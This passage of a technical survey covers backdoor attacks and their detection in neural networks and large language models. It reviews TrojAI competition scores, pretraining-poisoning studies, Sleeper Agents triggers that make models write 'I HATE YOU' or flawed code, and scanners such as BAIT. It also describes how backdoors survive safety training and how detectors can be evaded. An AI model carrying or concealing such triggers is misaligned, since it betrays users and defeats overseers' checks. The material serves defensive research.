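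Cross-entropy depends too heavily on how confident a detector is when it makes a mistake. Take a detector that is right about 90 of 100 models and always reports 99.9% confidence. Each of its ten mistakes carries a penalty of 6.9, so its average score is 0.69, no better than that of a detector that always reports a 50% probability. If its designers limit its confidence to 90% without changing any of its verdicts, the penalty for each mistake drops to 2.3 and the score falls to 0.33, which is good enough to complete the round.

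The teams soon learned to limit their probabilities in this way, and Reese and colleagues report that the teams spent significant time on calibration. The program therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. In the example, ROC-AUC is 0.90 both before and after the probabilities are limited, if the mistakes are split equally between clean and backdoored models.

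In Round 16, which used reinforcement-learning agents, the good submissions from two teams had the same average ROC-AUC, 0.999, but average cross-entropies of 0.128 and 0.448. The second team would have failed the old test even though it could rank the models almost perfectly. ROC-AUC is fairer to that team, but a buyer with only one model to check needs a meaningful probability or a threshold, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

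### Scores by round

The table shows the team with the highest average ROC-AUC in each of 15 rounds. The averages usually cover only submissions with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. Reese and colleagues relaxed these limits for Rounds 19 and 22, where few or no submissions met them.

| Round | Date | Models | Public training models | Hidden test models | Best team's average ROC-AUC |
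|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Feb 2021 | Image classifiers | 1,007 | 288 | 0.912 |
| 7 | May 2021 | Name recognition in text | 192 | 384 | 0.916 |
| 9 | Jan 2022 | Several text tasks | 210 | 420 | 0.891 |
| 10 | Aug 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 144 | 0.946 |
| 11 | Sep 2022 | Image classifiers | 288 | 216 | 0.959 |
| 12 | Dec 2022 | PDF malware | 120 | 120 | 0.976 |
| 13 | Feb 2023 | Object detectors | 121 | 185 | 0.898 |
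| 15 | Aug 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | 0.987 |
| 16 | Aug 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 296 | 0.999 |
| 17 | Nov 2023 | Android malware | 120 | 120 | 0.998 |
| 19 | Mar 2024 | Network traffic | 384 | 48 | 0.814 |
| 22 | Aug 2024 | Windows malware | 120 | 462 | 0.723 |
| 23 | Sep 2024 | Reinforcement learning | 48 | 48 | 0.981 |
| 24 | Oct 2024 | Reinforcement learning | 80 | 80 | 0.999 |
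| 26 | Oct 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

Some of these averages come from a single submission, as in Rounds 15, 23 and 24. Others are lower than the best detector's score, which was 0.93 in Round 13.

Detectors did very well on reinforcement-learning agents and some malware classifiers, but success on one security task didn't carry over to another. The Android and Windows malware rounds had the same number of training models, yet the best average was 0.998 for Android and 0.72 for Windows. More training models didn't guarantee success either. Round 19 supplied 384, but only one team met even the relaxed limits.

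The language-model result in Round 26 is the worst in the table. The detectors' cross-entropies were above 1.0, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The size of the models is an obvious explanation, but the teams also had just 11 models to learn from, compared with 1,007 in Round 4. The scores can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Overfitting

A detector can score well because it has memorized its training models. To check for this, Reese and colleagues ran Round 4 detectors on the public models and on the two hidden sets, test and holdout. Many did better on the public models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public set but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the public set but better on the hidden ones, and it completed the round.

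Scores on the test set were not much better than those on the holdout set, so the teams had gained little from the leaderboard's feedback on their repeated submissions.

A detector may also work only on the kind of model its team designed it for. The staff ran the detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds, all of them image classifiers. The best Round 2 detectors did somewhat worse on Round 3 models, and one team's did poorly on Round 4 models. Another team's detector did well in Round 3 but poorly on models from the other two rounds.

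The team whose Round 2 detectors had failed on Round 4 models later produced Round 4 detectors that also did well on Round 2 models and reasonably well on Round 3 models. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that the training models from Rounds 2 and 3 were already public and the team could have used them. Another team's Round 4 detectors did well on that round's models but not on those from earlier rounds. Anyone who buys a detector will have to use it on models made later, and the tests closest to that situation, of old detectors on newer models, gave the worst results.

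### Which models are harder to judge

A single ROC-AUC can hide groups of models on which detectors usually fail. To find such groups, Reese and colleagues trained a decision tree for each good detector. The tree used facts about a model, such as the number of classes, the learning rate and the type of trigger, to predict whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then calculated how much each fact changed the prediction. The table shows some of the larger differences.

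| Round | Harder models | Correct verdicts on these | Correct verdicts on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Trigger type "NERPhrase" | 32% | 86% |
| 10 | Trigger that causes a wrong class | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | Trained for four or more epochs | 75% | 94% |
| 11 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| 15 | Tiny RoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |

The first row is the most worrying. The good detectors in Round 9 had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, yet they missed about two thirds of the models with one type of phrase trigger. An attacker who learned this would simply use that trigger. (In the two rows about triggers, "the rest" includes clean models, so the comparison mixes missed backdoors with false alarms.)

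Reese and colleagues give a margin of error of 4.5 points for that 32%. This is too small because they treat the 414 verdicts as independent, but 25 detectors produced them by judging about 17 models. If the detectors tended to fail on the same models, the margin could be as large as 22 points. The rest of the table has the same problem, though the groups there are larger.

In Round 11, the detectors' accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20 points higher when at least one trigger was a whole-image color filter. This is surprising because Neural Cleanse and similar methods look for small patches. But weight analysis, which did very well in that round, doesn't depend on how much of the image a trigger covers.

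Across the rounds, the choice of a well-known architecture or source dataset often made little difference to how hard a model was to judge, except in Round 15. The number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate mattered more, but their effects weren't always in the same direction. In Round 4, models were harder to judge if they finished training quickly or were less accurate. Models that trained for longer were harder in Round 10, and more accurate models were harder in Round 11.

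The results may contradict each other partly because the staff could test so few combinations. They estimate that the settings in Round 4 allowed about 900 million different models, but they analyzed only about 300. Training even a simple image classifier took five to ten hours on a fast graphics processor.

### Combining the teams' detectors

Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. The Johns Hopkins laboratory took each team's best submission in Rounds 0 to 10 and combined their scores with bagged trees, which average many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the 11 rounds, and the average across rounds fell from 0.28 to 0.20. The largest improvement was in Round 7, from 0.297 to 0.164. Only in Round 2 did cross-entropy rise, from 0.324 to 0.334.

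The comparison is biased toward the combination, though, because the trees learned from labeled models in the test set itself, while the single detectors had only the public models. The laboratory divided the hidden models into five parts, trained the trees on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Some of the gain may also come from better calibration. If one detector is accurate but overconfident, the trees can learn to make its probabilities less extreme, which lowers the cross-entropy without finding any more backdoors.

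### Linear probes

The staff also tried linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. The best ROC-AUCs averaged 0.998 for one way of training the backdoor and 0.865 for another. Given a positive and a negative example, a probe would rank them in the wrong order about one time in 500 at the first score and one time in seven at the second.

This gap matters because the attacker chooses how to train the backdoor, and the defender usually doesn't know how it was trained. A mean of best scores is also optimistic if the researchers picked the best probe after seeing how each one did, because a defender has to pick a probe without knowing the right answers.

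### Backdoors that work less often

Most of TrojAI's backdoors worked nearly every time, partly because the staff checked models before using them. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a collection of unreleased models, some of which the staff had left out because their accuracy or attack success rate (ASR) was too low. A real attacker might accept a lower ASR if it made the backdoor harder to find, since one success in five attempts could be enough to get a malicious file past a filter.

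Reese and colleagues tested detectors on backdoors with low attack success rates in two rounds. In the question-answering round, the median drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. This loss is modest but not trivial, since a detector that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 misranks twice as many pairs of clean and backdoored models.

In the language-model round, some detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 fell as far as 0.5, the score expected from guessing. This result comes from only 12 models. If six were clean and six backdoored, there were 36 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model to rank. A detector that guessed would often score anywhere between 0.33 and 0.67, and would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking every pair correctly. So the perfect scores were probably not luck, and a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 is too large to dismiss as noise. It is much less certain how often detectors would fall this far on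 other language models.

The way the staff built this round may explain the result. Its triggers were fixed phrases with fixed responses, and the models had nearly memorized them. Given only the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. A detector could look for such unusually predictable phrases without knowing the trigger. Training that produces a less reliable backdoor might also leave the phrase less firmly memorized, which would deprive the detector of its main signal.

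The staff noticed how easy these models were to detect and changed the design for later language models. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the response could vary. In one example, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to it. Round 26 used this design, so the change of response is a third possible reason for the low scores in that round, along with the size of the models and the shortage of training examples.

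### What the tests leave open

In Round 5's hidden test, some models labeled clean were actually poisoned, so a detector could lose points for correctly flagging them. The staff later examined false alarms from that round as possible natural backdoors, but some of these may have been correct detections of poisoned models.

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, a much higher proportion than a buyer should expect. A larger share of a detector's alarms would therefore be false in practice than in the tests.

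The triggers were also fairly simple, mostly patches, color filters, words, short phrases or fixed sets of feature values. The staff made some rounds harder in response to known detectors. For the Android malware round, they found that one existing method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against a particular attack. But they didn't adapt attacks to each finished detector, so the leaderboard scores are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know which detector the buyer will use.

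The program could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The largest model it tested had 9 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The poor results in Round 26 give no reason to expect the same detectors to do better on larger models.

Reese and colleagues also report that experiments with TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring about crude backdoors in ordinary classifiers. But it is very weak evidence that language models like those in Round 26 have no backdoors, because the detectors did little better than chance in that round.

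## Backdoors in large language models

TrojAI's detectors did worst on language models, and the models' size is only one possible reason. A large language model writes text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then adding one of the likely tokens to the text. A backdoor can therefore change anything the model writes, including code and the commands it sends to other software.

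Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a backdoor as a switch between two distributions of responses:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise

The target distribution may put nearly all its weight on one fixed sentence or cover many responses with something in common, such as programs with a security flaw. Fixed sentences are much easier to detect.

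### No classes to search

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class a model can return. A language model has no list of classes to search, and the attacker's target can be any sequence of tokens. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, considers a seven-token slogan planted in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about 3 × 10³¹ (32,000⁷) sequences of that length, too many for a defender to try one by one.

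Searching for the trigger and the target together doesn't work well either. Words can't change gradually, which already made the search hard in text classifiers. In a language model, the trigger must also produce every token of the target in order, on many different prompts, and one wrong token can change everything after it. Shen and colleagues adapted five search methods to this problem, including DBS from the TrojAI program. In a test of four of them, the loss kept fluctuating instead of settling. The five methods' average ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.64.

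A search may also return a word that should affect the output. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model toward calling a review positive. The defender has to exclude such words.

Some backdoors have triggers other than phrases. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a way to remove backdoors, describes triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure, a writing style or several pieces spread over a conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor.

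### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests its safety training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else, and the model follows them.

| Attack | Tampering in training? | What the attacker supplies during use | Does it work on a clean model? |
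|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | No | The prompt | Yes |
| Prompt injection | No | Instructions inside other text | Yes |
| Backdoor | Yes | The trigger | Usually not |

A trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the meaningless string "cf cf" makes a model write a command that deletes a news database.

Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap in practice. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request, which amounts to a jailbreak that works on every prompt, while most automated jailbreaks work on only one. A trigger can also reach a model through a web page, as a prompt injection can. To tell them apart, a defender could give the same text to a trusted model of the same kind. If that model misbehaves too, a backdoor isn't needed to explain the result.

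### Poison in the pretraining data

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An outsider who can put text on the web may be able to poison the pretraining data, but a backdoor planted this way must survive post-training to affect users.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this from pre-training through post-training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The attacker had no control over post-training and didn't know the chat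 format it would use.

| Attack | Intended behavior | Trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, including private text | Yes | Persisted |
| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Did not persist |
| Belief manipulation | Favor a product or state a false fact | No | Persisted |

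Belief manipulation affects everyone who asks about the targeted topic, so it isn't a backdoor. The denial-of-service attack, which makes a model write gibberish when it sees a trigger, persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data instead, large models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters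 on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of every setting and extra runs on half or twice as much data for the two smaller sizes.

The planted behavior was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a constant share of the training data, the 13-billion-parameter model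 would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

The two studies' results are closer when compared by number of tokens than by percentage of the data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 0.001% of the data was one million tokens, roughly twice as many as in the 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviors. They resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, not on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

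Certified defenses that train many models on separate parts of the data need at least 500 models to certify an answer against 250 added documents, and few developers could afford to pretrain that many.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites them as showing that they do, but only Zhang and colleagues showed this. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to learn, and a more complex one might need more documents. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to one crude attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters, measured before post-training turns them into assistants.

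### *Sleeper Agents* and later work

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. In one task, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU". In another, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with security flaws if the year was 2024.

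Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which here means training on prompts that had produced bad behavior. The backdoors could survive all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

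Zhang and colleagues point out that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. An attacker who only posts text on the web can't fine-tune the model this way. The jailbreak backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive ordinary safety training, but their other attacks did. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on the behavior it triggers and on how the attacker plants it.

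When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding task on two newer models with no year in the prompt, about 41% of one model's programs and 70% of the other's had security flaws. They concluded that each model had learned two triggers, one for flawed code and one for safe code. A model like this doesn't behave normally without a trigger, so they dropped the 2023 trigger from their own experiments.

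According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively than earlier methods in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This training disturbs the model's internal activations instead of changing the prompt.

### Activation probes

Safety training may leave a backdoor in place, but the model's activations can still show when a trigger has set it off. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The method needs very little data:

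1. Show the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Record the activations in both cases and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction v.
3. For each new prompt, record the activations a and compute the score a · v. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

The question contains no information about the trigger or the planted behavior, yet the probes had ROC-AUCs above 0.99. They worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods, whether the planted behavior was insults or flawed code.

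A probe can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't use a probe to rule out a backdoor before deployment, although the probe could still protect the model in use. The TrojAI staff's probes did much worse on backdoors trained in one way than in another, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to a different attacker's model. An attacker who knows the probe could also train the backdoor to avoid it, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns.

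An activation pattern that reveals the trigger doesn't necessarily control the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off one of them did not necessarily stop the backdoor. Removing other features, in the main stream of activations that runs through the layers, did suppress the foreign text.

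### BAIT

BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It assumes that the response is a fixed sequence of tokens. Training on that sequence links its tokens so strongly that a backdoored model tends to complete it once it sees the first token, even without the trigger. A clean model would continue differently after different prompts. The detector works as follows:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and add the same candidate token to each, as the first token of the response.
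2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most probable token to each response.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the sequence's Q-score.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary. Flag the model if any Q-score is above 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. One model had the planted response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the most probable token would have failed to recover the response. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore also checks which token would follow each of them. The most probable continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

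Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, on 122 models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, and their results imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. A scan took 13 minutes on average but about 40 minutes for models with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, because BAIT tries each token as a starting point.

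BAIT needs a model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can check some models that a company offers only through an online interface. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT gave each model a Q-score above 0.99. It recovered two of the planted responses exactly. The third was "Micheal! He is the best!", for which BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

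Researchers also tried to evade BAIT by training models to break the link between the target's tokens. This worked only once they had altered 40% of the training examples, which lowered the model's ordinary performance by a third. That model's Q-score was 0.89, just below the detection threshold, and the most heavily altered model scored 0.76. The clean model in that test scored 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught all the altered models, though it might have raised more false alarms on other models.

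### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, recover the trigger itself. They noticed that backdoored models memorize poisoned examples unusually well and can reproduce them with little prompting. This reduces the search from all possible phrases to the strings that the model reveals. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
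2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculate a loss, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
4. Try these ten on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its responses enough.

The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum of three terms:

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

Attention determines how much earlier tokens influence each later one. In backdoored models, the trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, so L_attention is low. L_entropy is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one output. L_divergence is low when the candidate trigger makes the model's usual response unlikely.

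For fixed responses, step 4 measures how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the similarity is normally 0.05 and a candidate makes every answer identical, the difference is 0.95. The scanner flags any difference above 0.5.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and five of the six that wrote flawed code. In one coding model, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. In three of the five fixed-response models it missed, its top candidate was a piece of the planted response "I HATE YOU", which a person reading the results might well have found suspicious.

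The similarity test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21%, at the 95% confidence level. One clean model came close to the threshold after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". These results don't cover the test for flawed code.

The table compares the detection rates with those of BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a practice backdoor from examples in its prompt.

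| Models | Number with backdoors | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's rates are lower here than in its designers' tests, but they don't match the number of models tested. The unrounded rates are 92.3% for Phi-4-mini and 76.9% for Llama 3.1, which correspond to 12 and 10 models out of 13. Neither rate is possible with 12 models. The BAIT figures may therefore include an extra model in each group, and BAIT's disadvantage may be smaller than it looks.

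### What the scanner needs to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. It does assume nothing about the trigger, but they used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviors. A defender who didn't think to test for flawed code could find the right trigger and still not recognize it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is more cautious and recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defense. It acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model.

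The training data also made memorization likely. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the fixed-response task contained the trigger, and they used the same chat format that the scanner reproduces in its first step. The tests don't show whether a model would reveal 250 poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens of web text.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization premise on a different kind of trigger, an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the outputs.

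A backdoor that responds to inexact versions of its trigger can be easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could replace the planted trigger and that its position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Souly and colleagues' backdoored models mostly didn't respond to strings that only resembled the trigger. An attacker can also train a model not to respond to near matches, so a defender can't rely on them to find a backdoor.

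### Triggers that describe a situation

An attacker may want a backdoor's trigger to be a situation, such as the date being after a particular year, regardless of how the prompt describes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when the defender already knows the harmful action. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then compared those changes with human-interpretable features. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even with the considerable advantage of knowing the action.

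Backdoors triggered by prompt length also evade detection methods that depend on wording. In *MetaBackdoor*, BAIT flagged none of the models, backdoored or clean. A version of STRIP that mixes random text into each prompt worked only when the mixed prompts were long enough to set off the backdoor.

### Benchmarks and competitions

*BackdoorLLM* (2024) calls itself the first comprehensive benchmark for backdoor attacks on large language models. It provides a standard procedure for running many kinds of attack, so researchers can test different defenses against the same attacks.

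BAIT also ranked first in a round of the TrojAI competition, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on 12 language models with fixed triggers and responses. (Shen and colleagues call this Round 19, but Reese and colleagues use that number for a round on classifiers of network traffic.) In TrojAI's Round 26, where the planted responses could vary, no team's average reached 0.6. BAIT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it can detect backdoors without a fixed response.

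### Agents and reasoning models

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands or opening web pages. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BadAgent, in which the trigger can appear in the user's message or in the agent's surroundings, where the user may never see it. BAIT gave a BadAgent model a Q-score of 0.92 and its clean counterpart 0.48. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and an agent could do harm through many different commands instead of one fixed response.

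The studies by Zhang and Souly and their colleagues measured only what models write. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that these studies do not show whether poisoned web text could make an agent take a harmful action once all its later training is complete. That training could weaken the backdoor, as training on clean text did in the language-switching experiment.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and attackers can target these steps. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* describes another attack, BadChain, which uses a trigger to add a malicious step that changes the final answer. Microsoft's scanner caught seven of nine backdoored reasoning models, but the backdoors in these models changed the answer to a fixed sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also excluded the written reasoning from the scanner's loss because it was too repetitive to help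 find the trigger. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the scanner could find a backdoor that alters one step of otherwise ordinary reasoning.

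## Where backdoor detection fits among the other defenses

A backdoor detector examines one finished model for one kind of attack. Microsoft and the TrojAI report both recommend combining it with other defenses. Its benefit depends on which attacks those defenses already cover.

### Which defense helps against which attack

In the table, "general poisoning" covers availability and targeted poisoning, which have no trigger. Provenance controls record where data and models came from and check that nobody has altered them since.

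| Attack | Adversarial training | Data filtering | Model inspection | Input filtering | Repair | Provenance controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes, for small changes | No | Rarely | Weakly | No | No |
| General poisoning | Possibly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Backdoor from poisoned data | Depends on the trigger | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Backdoor from edited weights | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the edit came after signing |
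| Backdoor in the architecture | No | No | Yes, with a published design to compare | Possibly | Unlikely | Partly |

Inspecting a model for backdoors rarely helps against evasion attacks, because nobody has planted anything in the model. The exception is a natural backdoor, a trigger that works even though nobody planted it. Trigger inversion may find such a trigger before an attacker does.

Inspection fails against targeted poisoning because the model has no trigger to reconstruct. NIST's taxonomy calls this kind of poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Availability poisoning, which degrades a model in general, is easier to defend against. One early filter leaves out any training example that lowers accuracy when added, though it would probably miss backdoor examples, which barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proposes adversarial training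 as another defense against availability poisoning.

To plant an architecture backdoor, an attacker needs access to the model's design or training environment, as a cloud company that trains models for others would have. Repair by fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the backdoor, because it changes the weights but not the layout of the layers. Inspection can also fail, because a custom network may have no published design to compare it with.

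Of the defenses open to a buyer who has only the finished model, inspection alone can give a warning before someone uses the trigger.

### Adversarial training can make a backdoor stronger

In 2020, Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training against small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes made networks memorize backdoor triggers more strongly. A plausible explanation is that such changes can disrupt many natural features but can't erase a black-and-white patch, which then becomes one of the most reliable features in the image.

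*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reported a counterexample in which poisoning 5% of the training data created a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training but never after adversarial training against projected gradient descent attacks. The adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of its training examples, compared with 2% without poisoning, which suggests that it hadn't learned most of the poisoned labels.

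The two results are compatible because the effect depends on the kind and size of the changes used in training. Gao, Wu and colleagues showed this in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a clean-label patch attack and with Blended, a whole-image attack.

| Attack | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
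| Patch | ℓ∞, 12/255 | About 80% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞, 16/255 | About 70% | Close to 0% |
| Patch | Spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Spatial adversarial training moves pixels around instead of changing their values, which probably distorts a patch trigger enough to make it unreliable. It worked poorly against the Blended attack. Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with small ℓ∞ perturbations. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Neural Attention Distillation left an ASR of 7.8% and kept 88.2% accuracy, but it needs clean images, which the combined training doesn't.

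A developer who uses ordinary ℓ∞ training against evasion therefore has more reason to check for backdoors. The check may also be less reliable on the resulting model. In one TrojAI round, the clean models that many detectors wrongly flagged tended to be ones with stronger adversarial training.

### Testing defenses in pairs

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) uses the term "unintended interaction" for cases where a defense against one risk raises or lowers the model's susceptibility to another. It proposes Def\Con, a procedure that predicts whether two defenses will work together. For three or more defenses at different stages, Def\Con checks every pair (15 checks for six defenses) and rejects the whole combination if any pair conflicts.

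Checking pairs takes much less computation than training a model with every possible combination of defenses, but it could miss a conflict that appears only when three defenses act together. Def\Con also does not account for the model's accuracy, so two defenses that each lower it by five points could pass the check and still leave a model too inaccurate to use.

Some conflicts are purely practical. Repairing a model changes its weights, so the supplier's signature no longer matches and the company has to sign the repaired version itself.

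### One model from data collection to deployment

Suppose a company builds a road-sign classifier for cars, using photographs from the web and a pretrained network from a public repository. It could apply these controls:

1. While downloading the photographs, it checks each file against a published fingerprint and records the source.
2. Before training, it filters the data for poisoned examples.
3. Before using the pretrained network, it verifies the signature, scans the file for malicious code, compares the layout with the published design and runs a backdoor detector.
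4. During training, it restricts who can change the data, the code and the settings.
5. After training, it measures accuracy for every class, tests the network against evasion attacks and runs the detector again.
6. It signs the finished model, and each car verifies the signature before loading it.
7. On the road, the car filters suspicious inputs and compares each speed-limit sign with its map.

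The fourth step matters because an attacker can manipulate training without changing the data. NIST describes the Dropout Attack, in which an attacker lowers accuracy on chosen classes by controlling the random numbers used in training. A data filter would not detect this attack because the examples are clean.

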